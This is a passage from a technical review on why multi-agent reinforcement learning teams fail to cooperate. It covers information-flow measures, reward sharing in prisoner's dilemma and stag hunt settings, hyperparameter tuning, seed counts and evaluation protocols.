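
SMAX is a faster re-implementation of SMAC. Hanabi is a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own. Overcooked V2, unlike V1, hides some information from the agents.

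Memory use was above the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16. Ten scenarios showed directed influence without same-step coupling. Two thirds of the SMAX maps of each kind passed the test for private information flow, so the redesign may not have increased the need for teammates' information as intended. But there were only three maps of the newer kind, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

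On the Overcooked V1 layout Asymmetric Advantages, the recurrent team's return was typically 220 points lower than the feed-forward team's. A recurrent network can in principle do anything a feed-forward network can, so a deficit like this points to difficulties in training and does not prove that memory has no value in the task. In Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25, the median gain from memory was 0.28 points. The gain may be small because the current observation contains nearly everything a player needs, but Tessera and colleagues also note that the agents failed to make good use of their recurrent networks.

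### How much a pass means

The rule for passing is lenient in two ways. Tessera and colleagues took the highest value among the agents and then the highest among the training configurations, so one agent in one configuration is enough. That value also only has to exceed the mean of the shuffled baseline, not a high percentile of it. If a measure picked up nothing real and its estimates scattered evenly around that mean, a single configuration would pass half the time, and at least one of four independent configurations would pass 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

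The true rate of false passes is unknown because the four configurations are not fully independent. The rule does exclude some scenarios, since 13 failed on coupling. Tessera and colleagues describe it as conservative, which is true for claims of absence, because a scenario fails only if no agent shows the property under any configuration. Failures are therefore more informative than passes. For example, all five Overcooked V1 layouts passed on coupling with values of only 0.01 or 0.02.

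The estimates also have a more basic problem. If they were exact, private information flow would be zero in every team, because a trained agent's action depends only on its own observations, its own memory and chance. Someone who knew the agent's full history and current observation could learn nothing more about its action by looking at a teammate. Memory use and coupling would also be zero in teams with feed-forward networks.

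The published estimates of memory use are sometimes far from zero even for agents that have no memory. For feed-forward IPPO agents on the Ant robot, the estimate is 0.46. This is probably because the estimator has to hold the current observation constant, which it can do only roughly when the observation has many continuous features. Past observations resemble the current one, so they seem to add information. Comparing the estimates with shuffled data does not correct this error, because shuffling the actions also breaks their link to the current observation.

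Private information flow may still be a rough sign that teammates know different things. It was above the baseline in one of five layouts in Overcooked V1 and in nine of eleven in V2, which fits how the designers changed the game. But a value above the baseline does not prove that one agent used another's information.

Directed influence can be genuinely positive because it leaves out agent j's current observation, through which a teammate's latest move or message may arrive. It can also be positive when neither agent influences the other, for example when two predators follow the same prey. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are statistical, not causal, although they use the phrase "genuine causal influence" in their rule for directed influence.

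None of these problems affects the comparison of returns with and without memory, so for a new task it is better to start with retrained teams and then use the information measures to work out what the agents might be doing.

### Whether particle environments are too simple

The audit is relevant to a common complaint about the particle environments. Ellis and colleagues describe them as "simple communication-oriented challenges" and contrast them with SMACv2, where agents have to handle a wide range of situations. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, instead criticise SMAC for emphasising skills such as surviving enemy attacks, which they argue matter little in fully cooperative work. Their own set of cooperative tasks includes Simple Spread, which they note becomes harder with more agents.

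In the audit, the particle environments were the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria. Memory did not help in Hanabi or Overcooked, and no SMACv2-style map showed coupling, so at most four of the original SMAC maps and one MaBrax robot could also have met all four. A task with small observations and few agents can evidently make agents depend more on each other than a visually complex battle does.

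However, the suite consisted of only three tasks, and a perfect record is easier to achieve with three than with eleven. The tasks also passed for different reasons:

- In Speaker-Listener, directed influence was above 0.15, the highest of the three, as one would expect when the listener can learn the goal only from the speaker.
- In Simple Spread, memory use and private information flow were highest. Tessera and colleagues take this to mean that agents respond to each other's movements to avoid choosing the same landmark.
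- In Simple Reference, the values were low. MAPPO agents with memory had a directed influence of only 0.03, but the task still passed.

A separate experiment supports the idea that agents in Simple Spread rely on what they see. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of feed-forward IPPO agents, and the return fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference. The noise affected observations of both landmarks and teammates, so the result does not show whether the agents were relying on landmarks, teammates or both.

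A gain from memory also doesn't prove that a task requires memory. The median gain was 14.84 points in Speaker-Listener, 6.50 in Simple Reference and 2.50 in Simple Spread. But in Speaker-Listener the speaker can repeat the right message at every step, so a listener without memory should do almost as well as one with it. The large gain there suggests that the recurrent agents found a good communication code more reliably.

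The tasks' rules show more clearly what they require. Speaker-Listener requires communication. Simple Spread requires several agents but doesn't strictly require them to respond to their teammates. Ignoring teammates lowers the return somewhat through collisions and longer routes, and an ablation that hides them would measure how much. The criticism that the tasks are "too simple" is therefore fair if the aim is to test agents on large teams or in varied situations, but it is not a good reason to dismiss Speaker-Listener as a test of whether two agents can learn to communicate.

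The audit reports no results for predator-prey, so it does not contradict the 2018 experiment in which Barton and colleagues found almost no influence among predators. That experiment also used a different algorithm, MADDPG, and a different measure, convergent cross mapping. Replacing one predator with a pendulum kept the effects of a shared target from being mistaken for influence. Directed influence has no such safeguard, so the same predators might well score low on convergent cross mapping and high on directed influence.

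Retraining would help show whether the predators in predator-prey need to watch one another. The experimenter trains one team of predators that can see each other and one that cannot. Both teams face the same prey with a fixed policy, because a prey that kept learning would adapt differently to each team. If both teams catch the prey equally often, the task can explain why the predators ignore each other. If the team that can see each other does clearly better, watching teammates helps, and if predators still ignore each other, the cause is something other than the task.

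## Check what the reward pays each agent to do

Even when a task requires cooperation, selfish agents may have learned correctly, because helping can lower the helper's own return.

Write down each agent's reward as the code computes it. Then fix the partners' policies and run the agent once with a policy that helps and once with a policy that does not. Compare the agent's own return between the two runs, and do the same for the team's return, using whole episodes. The result can depend on what the partners do, so repeat the comparison with partners that help and with partners that do not.

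A policy is a best reply if no other policy would give the agent a higher return against the same partners. In an equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best reply to the others. If helping raises the team's return but is never the best reply, the reward explains the selfishness. If helping is always the best reply and the agents still do not help, something has gone wrong in learning.

Fixing the partners' policies rather than their actions is important because a partner that returns favours later in the episode can make helping worthwhile. Replaying its recorded actions would hide this.

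### A prisoner's dilemma with partly shared reward

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Now replace each agent's reward with a mix:

reward = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × team average

At α = 0 the reward is purely individual, and at α = 1 it is fully shared. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, the team average is 2.5, so an agent's reward is:

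| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 2.5α |
| Agent defects | 5 − 2.5α | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − 2.5α, which means α > 0.8. Against a defector, it is better if 2.5α > 1, which means α > 0.4.

Both agents defect when α is below 0.4 and cooperate when it is above 0.8. In between, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so in the stable outcomes one agent cooperates and the other defects. An even mix of individual and shared reward (α = 0.5) falls in this range. The team then earns 5 instead of 6, and one agent appears to exploit the other even though half of its reward is shared.

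The thresholds depend on four payoffs: T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator when α exceeds 2(T − R)/(T − S), and to a defector when α exceeds 2(P − S)/(T − S).

### A stag hunt is a different problem

In a stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium, but a risky one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. An agent gains nothing by defecting on a partner that cooperates, since 4 is more than 3. But an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too.

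If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 0.5. With shared reward, this threshold falls to 0.5 − 0.75α, and it reaches zero at α = 2/3.

Sharing the reward does not always remove the risk of cooperating. If the lone cooperator loses 2 instead of getting 0, a selfish agent does better by cooperating only when p is above 0.75, and an agent with a fully shared reward (α = 1) only when p is above 0.125. Mutual defection is then still an equilibrium at α = 1, because a lone attempt to cooperate lowers the team average from 1 to 0.5.

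In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt in which hunting together gave each agent a reward of 2 and foraging always gave 1. They varied the payoff for hunting alone, and selfish pairs did poorly when it was low enough. Making one agent value both agents' payoffs equally improved the outcome almost as much as doing so for both, though it did not guarantee success. In some five-player games, even several such agents did not help.

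A recent language model showed the same caution. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work together for a fully shared reward, and separately tested them in a stag hunt that needed six of eight agents to cooperate. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but did not become more openly self-interested. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but this reasoning fits the payoffs, since an agent has no reason to desert a hunt that enough others will join.

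A team's failure to cooperate in a stag hunt therefore needs another explanation, such as too little joint exploration early in training, whereas the reward alone is enough to explain it in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Find the payoffs in a longer task

Most tasks have no single action called "cooperate", so the experimenter has to compare whole policies. Leibo and colleagues did this in Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time but earn no points.

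Independent deep Q-learning agents trained for 40 million steps in versions of the game that differed in how fast the apples grew back and how long a removal lasted. The agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. They fired because removing a rival leaves more apples for the agent that stays.

To measure the incentive, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the easy settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings. They played these policies against each other in each version of the game and averaged the returns to get a two-by-two payoff table. Where the table showed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

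In Gathering, agents with larger networks were more aggressive, because aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

A task can also look like a dilemma without being one. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared returns for every possible number of cooperators and defectors in a team. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties and not at all once it is bare. An agent got a higher return with the greedy policy whatever the others did, so this was a real dilemma.

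In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives its eater 1 point, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating red therefore gives the eater more immediately, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and each agent also earns points when its teammates eat the new green ones. Agents generally earned more with policies that led them to eat more green mushrooms. PPO agents trained from scratch with all five players still ate almost only red ones, which Willis and colleagues attribute to the long delay before the benefit of eating green arrives. Agents that started alone and gradually gained teammates did learn to value the green ones. The selfish-looking behaviour here was therefore a learning failure, whereas in Commons Harvest it was a sensible response to the reward.

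A comparison like this covers only the policies the experimenter tried. It also helps to freeze a set of helpful partners and train one new agent against them on its own reward. If that agent learns to exploit them and earns more reward than a helpful policy would, it has a real incentive not to cooperate.

### What the common environments reward

In the Farama Foundation's Simple Spread, the local part of the reward is only the collision penalty, so an agent that covers an empty landmark improves its own reward as much as its teammates'. The default local_ratio of 0.5 therefore differs from the even mix that failed in the prisoner's dilemma, despite the similar weighting.

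The default reward creates a small conflict between individual and team interests over collisions. Suppose a move reduces the summed distances by d over the rest of the episode but causes one collision with a teammate. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.5d and loses 0.5, so it benefits if d is above 1. The three agents together gain 1.5d and lose 1, so the team benefits if d is above about 0.67. The reward can therefore make agents slightly too cautious, but it does not explain why a team would leave a landmark uncovered.

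By contrast, the local half of the reward in Farama Foundation's Simple Reference depends on the agent's own success. If a message brings the partner one unit closer to its target, the partner's reward rises by 0.75 and the sender's by 0.25. An agent chooses its message and its movement together, so it can send a useful message without giving up a move. The reward therefore favors helping, but the sender learns from a signal a third as strong as the partner's.

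Predator-prey games differ in which predators they reward for a catch. If only the predator that touches the prey earned points, a predator would get nothing for blocking the prey's escape so that a teammate could catch it. Simple Tag avoids this by rewarding all predators equally. Wolfpack, the second game that Leibo and colleagues studied, rewards every wolf within a certain distance of the catch. More wolves were present at each catch when that distance or the bonus for hunting together was larger.

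These differences matter for a well-known 2021 result. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* tested algorithms on four games, using five seeds and default settings. In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, where both players see the whole game, independent DQN did better than several multi-agent methods, although MAPPO scored highest. Results were similar whether each player was rewarded for its own hits or for both players' hits. The players cannot block each other, so each can shoot as many aliens as possible.

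In Simple Tag, the study concluded that independent learners performed well individually but failed to cooperate. The predators all received the same reward, so selfish rewards cannot be the reason. The study attributed the failure to the lack of parameter sharing, but the MAPPO predators did not share parameters either and scored much higher. Nobody tuned the algorithms, so poor settings could also explain part of the gap.

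### How much reward to share

If full sharing removes the conflict of interest, it might seem the obvious choice. Several experiments suggest that a little self-interest can be better.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided each agent's reward among its own payoff, its team's average and the average of the whole population. They call this division the agent's credo. In their main experiment, six PPO agents in three teams of two played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns nothing directly.

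Purely selfish agents did worst. Agents with fully shared reward averaged 230.3 each, while agents rewarded with 20% of their own payoff and 80% of the population average (α = 0.8) averaged 305.5, which is 33% more. The two figures are comparable because sharing only redistributes the points. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners earned so much from the pickers that they had little incentive to start picking. With a little self-interest, two cleaned and four picked, which was the better division of labour.

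Sharing rewards mostly within each two-agent team also worked well. When each agent's reward was 20% its own payoff and 80% its team's average, the mean was 299.4, because two of the three teams each supplied one cleaner. All these results come from eight seeds per setting.

Willis and colleagues looked for the least reward sharing that would make selfish agents cooperate. They started with seven agents trained on individual reward and increased the sharing in stages. The table gives the mean total reward over five seeds, with their measure of sharing converted to α.

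| α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.82 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.88 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.91 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the threshold for Commons Harvest between 0.78 and 0.82, where the total reward jumps, and the threshold for Clean Up between 0.82 and 0.88. More sharing brought no further gain, and the small declines above the threshold were not statistically significant. In separate training runs, the threshold level also did better than full sharing. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger individual incentive makes it easier for agents to learn from their own actions and reduces the risk of lazy agents.

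In Commons Harvest, seven agents with nearly full reward sharing still collected fewer apples in total than one agent trained alone. They would have collected more if six had stayed in an empty corner. Since their interests were almost the same, the remaining loss came from difficulty learning to coordinate.

Individual reward can work better than shared reward when each agent's work is largely separate. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones trained on individual reward outperformed those trained on shared reward at all five task densities. It attributed this to a clearer signal about each drone's contribution, particularly in larger teams.

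Individual reward can fail completely when helping brings the helper nothing. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave several language-model agents one private number each and asked for a sorted list of all the numbers. An agent rewarded for its own success can submit a full list without sending its number to the others, and sending it uses tokens, which lowers the reward. Jha and colleagues report that agents trained on individual reward failed to coordinate, while a shared reward produced working teams. They rewarded the whole team if any agent succeeded. They argue that averaging individual successes would have encouraged agents to solve the problem separately and then debate the answer.

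Zarov and colleagues also trained useful organisations of up to nine agents with fully shared reward and large batches of training data. They did not compare different amounts of sharing, so their result shows that full sharing can work, but not that it is best.

A high total can also hide a very unequal division. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents to take others' outcomes into account in three social dilemmas and found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. The inequality doesn't matter for a team of warehouse robots with one owner, but it does if the agents represent different people.

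Full sharing is therefore a good diagnostic setting but not always the best final one. If a team has individual or mixed rewards, you can retrain it at several values of α, such as 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and compare the total of the original, unmixed rewards. If cooperation appears only above some value, conflicting incentives were at least part of the cause. If the team fails even at α = 1, selfish rewards cannot have caused that failure, but full sharing may have made it harder for each agent to learn what it contributed.

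## Rule out tuning, seeds and implementation

If a team fails to cooperate even though its task requires and rewards cooperation, the next things to check are the code and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the network size and the amount of exploration.

Before blaming anything deeper, take these precautions:

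1. Test the code on cases with a known answer. Run a scripted team that cooperates and check that the program logs the return you calculated by hand. Then change one agent's message and check that the input to its teammate's network changes too.
2. Train with the same code on a control task that other researchers have solved, preferably one that resembles the failing task. If the team fails there as well, suspect the code or the settings.
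3. Give every method the same tuning budget, counted in settings tried, seeds per setting and training steps.
4. Choose the settings with one set of seeds and measure the result with new ones.
5. Report the outcome of every run, and a confidence interval for every average.

New seeds are necessary because the setting that performs best out of many has usually also been lucky. Suppose that 20 settings each lead to cooperation in 10% of seeds. If the experimenter tries each setting with three seeds, the chance that at least one of the 60 runs produces cooperation is 99.8%. The setting used in that run will look like the best one, but it will still lead to cooperation in only about 10% of new seeds.

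### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) tuned nine algorithms in the same way and compared them on 25 tasks with fully shared rewards. They ran a grid search for each algorithm on one task from each environment, training three seeds for every combination of a few chosen hyperparameter values. They then used the best combination for all tasks in that environment, with five seeds per task.

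The table shows the highest average return that each algorithm reached on four of the tasks. IA2C and MAA2C use advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO. IA2C has individual critics, while MAA2C has a centralised one. COMA uses a centralised critic to compare each agent's action with the other actions the agent could have taken. In Tag, the prey followed a fixed policy.

| Algorithm | Speaker-Listener | Spread | Tag | Warehouse, four robots |
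|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | −18.36 | −132.63 | 22.18 | 0.72 |
| IA2C | −12.60 | −134.43 | 17.44 | 26.34 |
| IPPO | −13.10 | −133.86 | 19.44 | 31.82 |
| MADDPG | −13.56 | −141.70 | 12.50 | 0.54 |
| COMA | −30.40 | −204.31 | 8.72 | 1.16 |
| MAA2C | −10.71 | −129.90 | 19.95 | 32.50 |
| MAPPO | −10.68 | −133.54 | 18.52 | 49.42 |
| VDN | −15.95 | −131.03 | 24.50 | 0.80 |
| QMIX | −11.56 | −126.62 | 31.18 | 0.30 |

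COMA did worst on all the particle tasks. In Speaker-Listener, Papoudakis and colleagues identify a poor local optimum with a return of about −17, which is probably a listener that ignores the message and waits in the middle. IQL ended close to that return, COMA ended below it, and MAPPO did much better. Speaker-Listener is therefore a useful control task. If a new implementation of MAPPO earns no more than such a listener, something is wrong with the code or the settings.

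In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only after completing a delivery, and five of the nine algorithms delivered almost nothing. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that these algorithms need more frequent rewards to learn from. But four of the five (IQL, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX) trained for only 4 million steps because they are off-policy, meaning that they reuse old experience. The on-policy algorithms trained for 40 million. COMA, the fifth, failed even with 40 million steps, so training length cannot be the whole explanation, but the other four might have succeeded with equal training.

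All nine algorithms failed in one small game when the penalties were large. In the game, two agents each choose among three actions at each of 25 steps. The best joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and some mismatches incur a penalty. Without the penalty, every algorithm earned essentially the full 250. With a penalty of 25 or more, every algorithm converged on the safe action and earned 50. A failure shared by nine different methods is unlikely to come from one method's settings, so here it makes sense to examine the task and how the agents explore it.

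### The same algorithm with different settings

Three studies from 2020 and 2021 showed that results depend heavily on configuration. All three used SMAC's StarCraft battles, where a high win rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are coordinating.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained IPPO on 16 maps with only mild tuning. IPPO matched or beat QMIX on several hard maps, although its critics use only local observations. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspected that PPO's clipping protects IPPO from some forms of non-stationarity.

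In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tuned MADDPG and QMIX with a grid search as large as the one for MAPPO and IPPO. On three particle tasks with ten seeds each, MAPPO did about as well as QMIX, and IPPO scored slightly lower on the two communication tasks. On most of the 23 SMAC maps, both PPO methods did at least as well as QMIX.

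In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) instead looked for better settings for QMIX. The table compares median win rates from the three studies on three difficult maps.

| Algorithm and study | corridor | 6h_vs_8z | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, earlier results that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quote | 0% | 9% | 80% |
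| IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | 100% | 88% | 84% |
| QMIX, Yu and colleagues | 84% | 9% | 83% |
| QMIX before tuning, Hu and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| QMIX tuned for each map, Hu and colleagues | 100% | 93% | 93% |

MAPPO and QMIX both went from never winning on corridor to nearly always winning. Anyone who had seen only the losses could easily have blamed MAPPO's centralised critic or QMIX's restriction on how individual values combine.

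The results on 6h_vs_8z are more troubling because Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX and still reached only 9%. Hu and colleagues reached 93% with settings chosen for that map, and 84% with settings chosen on two other maps. Differences in game version or training length may explain part of the gap, but Yu and colleagues' search, though fair, evidently missed settings that worked.

Several of the changes that helped QMIX are details that a paper might not mention. Hu and colleagues replaced the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and this alone raised the win rate on corridor by 100 points. On 6h_vs_8z, they reduced random exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, which raised the win rate by 38 points, but training collapsed when they used 1 million steps. An experimenter who tried only 100,000 and 1 million steps would have missed the benefit.

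They also compared QMIX again with newer variants that its critics had designed to be less restrictive. Earlier papers had reported that these variants did better. After the same search for every method, QMIX averaged 94.9% on the hard maps, while Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%. With five runs per experiment, these differences are too small to prove that QMIX is better, but the variants' reported advantage had disappeared.

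PPO settings that are standard for single-agent tasks can cause the failure. In single-agent control, researchers commonly split each batch of experience into 32 or 64 mini-batches and reuse it for tens of passes. Yu and colleagues found that with just four mini-batches, MAPPO failed on every SMAC map they selected for the test, while a single undivided batch gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. More mini-batches and more passes also hurt performance in Spread, but made no difference to the final return in the two easier communication tasks. A bad setting can therefore go unnoticed if the task used to check it is too easy.

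### What the extended benchmark of 2025 added

The 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on a wider range of fully cooperative tasks. Methods that had led on SMAC often did worse than older baselines. In a large foraging task with seven agents, MAA2C had a return of 0.71 and MAPPO 0.57, while QMIX had 0.06 and three newer exploration methods (EOI, EMC and MASER) had 0.04 or less. The ranking of the first three reversed in Cooperative Pong, where two agents keep a ball in play. QMIX had a return of 199.57, MAPPO 13.22 and MAA2C −0.33.

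This benchmark gave on-policy and off-policy methods the same number of steps, so it helps answer the warehouse question. In a harder version of the four-robot task, QMIX still made no deliveries after 40 million steps. But QPLEX, another value-decomposition method, scored 11.73, and CDS, an exploration method based on QPLEX, scored 27.37. Value decomposition therefore does not always fail when rewards are sparse.

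Every algorithm failed in Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen where the highest average return was 0.13. Poor settings could be the cause, rather than the kitchen being too hard for current methods, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings or those from the original papers. They did so partly because tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests. On another Overcooked layout, however, MAA2C earned 487.80 and MAPPO 0.30, although both train individual policies with a centralised critic. Such a large gap between similar methods is a good reason to check MAPPO's settings before looking for a deeper cause.

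Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can also take very different amounts of computing time. On average across the warehouse tasks, MAA2C took 9 hours to train and EMC took 19 days. With a fixed computing budget, an experimenter could try about 50 settings of MAA2C for every one of EMC, so it is important to say whether steps or computing time were equal.

### Teams tuned for cooperation under disturbance

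Tuning usually aims for the highest return in an undisturbed simulator. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to teams tuned this way when conditions change. They varied 15 hyperparameters one at a time for MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO) on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor drones, traffic lights and power grids.

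The reported total of 82,620 experiments is 5 seeds × 27 evaluation settings × 18 tasks × 34 configurations. This counts each trained team 27 times, once per evaluation setting, so the formula gives 3,060 trained teams.

Li and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the return without disturbance. Robustness is the return while a disturbance continues, such as noise in the observations or random actions by one agent. Resilience is the return after a disturbance has ended and left the team in an unusual state.

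Tuning alone raised cooperation by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These gains may be somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same three scores to choose the best settings for each task. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

Teams with a higher return without disturbances also tended to cope better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. In one example, settings that improved the return without disturbances made the team significantly less robust and resilient. A team that coped with one kind of disturbance did not necessarily cope with another. For example, a team that tolerated small errors in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent received noisy observations.

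Replacing a teammate or scrambling observations may lower a team's return only because the training settings produced a fragile team. Repeating the test on teams trained with several good settings helps to check this.

The study also contradicts some standard advice. Yu and colleagues found that rescaling the critic's targets never hurt and was critical in Spread. Li and colleagues found that PopArt, one such method, lowered all three scores on average in their tasks and had little effect in the particle environments and SMAC. Parameter sharing also lowered the average scores, although it helped when the agents were alike. Published settings are a good starting point, but a search is still needed.

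### The evaluation protocol and whether papers follow it

Single-agent research had already shown that results from a few seeds can be misleading. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed in a 2018 study and got learning curves that did not overlap. The survey also describes a later analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing five-run averages on Atari games produced false positives more than half the time.

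*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022. A third of those papers reported no proper measure of uncertainty. Results for QMIX on one SMAC map varied widely between papers, even when the game version, training length and all other reported details matched.

They also showed that the choice of tasks can change the result of a comparison. QMIX did better than VDN over the 14 maps of the original SMAC experiments. In the same data, there was no difference between them on a plausible selection of six of those maps, two from each level of difficulty.

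The main requirements of their protocol are:

- ten independent training runs for each algorithm and task;
- 2 million training steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy ones, as defaults;
- 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, and 320 for the best joint policy found during training;
- 95% confidence intervals for every task;
- the same computing budget for tuning every baseline;
- publication of all hyperparameters, code-level choices, raw data and code.

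Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising results across tasks with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. This prevents one outlying run from determining which algorithm looks best. But it is a poor way to look for rare cooperation, because if only one run in ten cooperates on a task, the interquartile mean for that task discards that run.

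Ten runs may also be too few for reliable intervals. The recommended intervals use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores to estimate how much an average could vary. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that these intervals failed too often with few seeds, and put the minimum at about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) repeated the audit for 29 papers from April to December 2022. Reporting of uncertainty had not meaningfully improved, and QMIX results still varied widely except on easy maps. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%. The protocol appeared only in September 2022, probably too late for many of these papers to follow it, so the audit is better evidence of existing habits than of the protocol's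 influence. But two of the large studies from 2025 also fall short of the protocol. Papadopoulos and colleagues used five seeds and 75% intervals, and Li and colleagues used five seeds.

### How many seeds it takes to find rare cooperation

An average over five seeds can hide very different outcomes. In the Climbing game, Papoudakis and colleagues report a return of 195.00 ± 67.82 for IQL. Two agents play the same payoff table for 25 steps. The best joint action pays 11, and the next best pay 7, 6 and 5. The agents' observations never change, so a trained IQL team repeats one joint action, and its return must be 25 times one of the payoffs.

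The only set of five such returns with a mean of 195 and a standard deviation of 67.82 is 275, 275, 175, 125 and 125. (Papoudakis and colleagues label 67.82 a 95% confidence interval, but it fits a standard deviation exactly.) Two of the five IQL teams therefore seem to have found the best joint action. IPPO never found it, scoring 175 in all five runs. The averages of 195 and 175 show only a slight advantage for IQL.

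If a setting leads to cooperation in a share p of seeds, the chance that none of n independent runs with different seeds produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10% and five seeds, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Bringing the chance below 5% takes 29 seeds, because n has to exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4.

| Share of seeds that cooperate | Chance that 5 seeds miss it | Chance that 10 seeds miss it | Seeds needed to bring the chance below 5% |
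|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

When all n seeds fail, the same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% after five failed seeds, 26% after ten and 3% after 100.

A search over settings makes the problem worse. Suppose only one setting in the grid can produce cooperation, and it does so in 10% of seeds. With three seeds per setting, the chance of seeing even one success is 27%. Now suppose the experimenter draws settings at random instead and runs one seed of each. If 5% of settings can produce cooperation, each in 10% of seeds, then each run has a 0.5% chance of success, and the experimenter needs 598 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

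Every run from the search is therefore worth saving, including those whose settings did not score best. If one team cooperates, the next step is to test it on new episodes and check that its agents respond to one another. A confirmed success shows that the task, reward and network allow cooperation, so the remaining question is why training so rarely produces it.

### What "tuning ruled out" can mean

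A finite search cannot prove that no good settings exist. When Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX and similar methods, they considered two optimisers, two learning rates, three batch sizes, three sizes of the memory that stores past experience, four values of a parameter for estimating returns and four exploration schedules. A full grid would have 576 combinations but cover only two learning rates. Changing one hyperparameter at a time, as Li and colleagues did, takes far fewer runs but can miss settings that work only in combination.

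"Tuning ruled out" can only mean that a search of a stated size found no settings that produced cooperation. For example, a paper could report that agents failed to cooperate in all 300 runs (60 settings, five seeds each, 10 million steps per run), while agents trained with the same code solved a similar control task. Readers can then judge how likely the search was to miss settings that work.

The search can reasonably stop once it has covered the published settings for similar tasks and the best results no longer lie at the edge of the ranges tried. If the highest learning rate did best, for example, the search should first extend to higher ones. Later experiments may also need some retuning, because an agent with frozen teammates may learn best with different settings from those that suit a team learning together. Without retuning, a bad learning rate could make it look as if freezing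 the teammates did not help.

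## Rule out limits of the architecture

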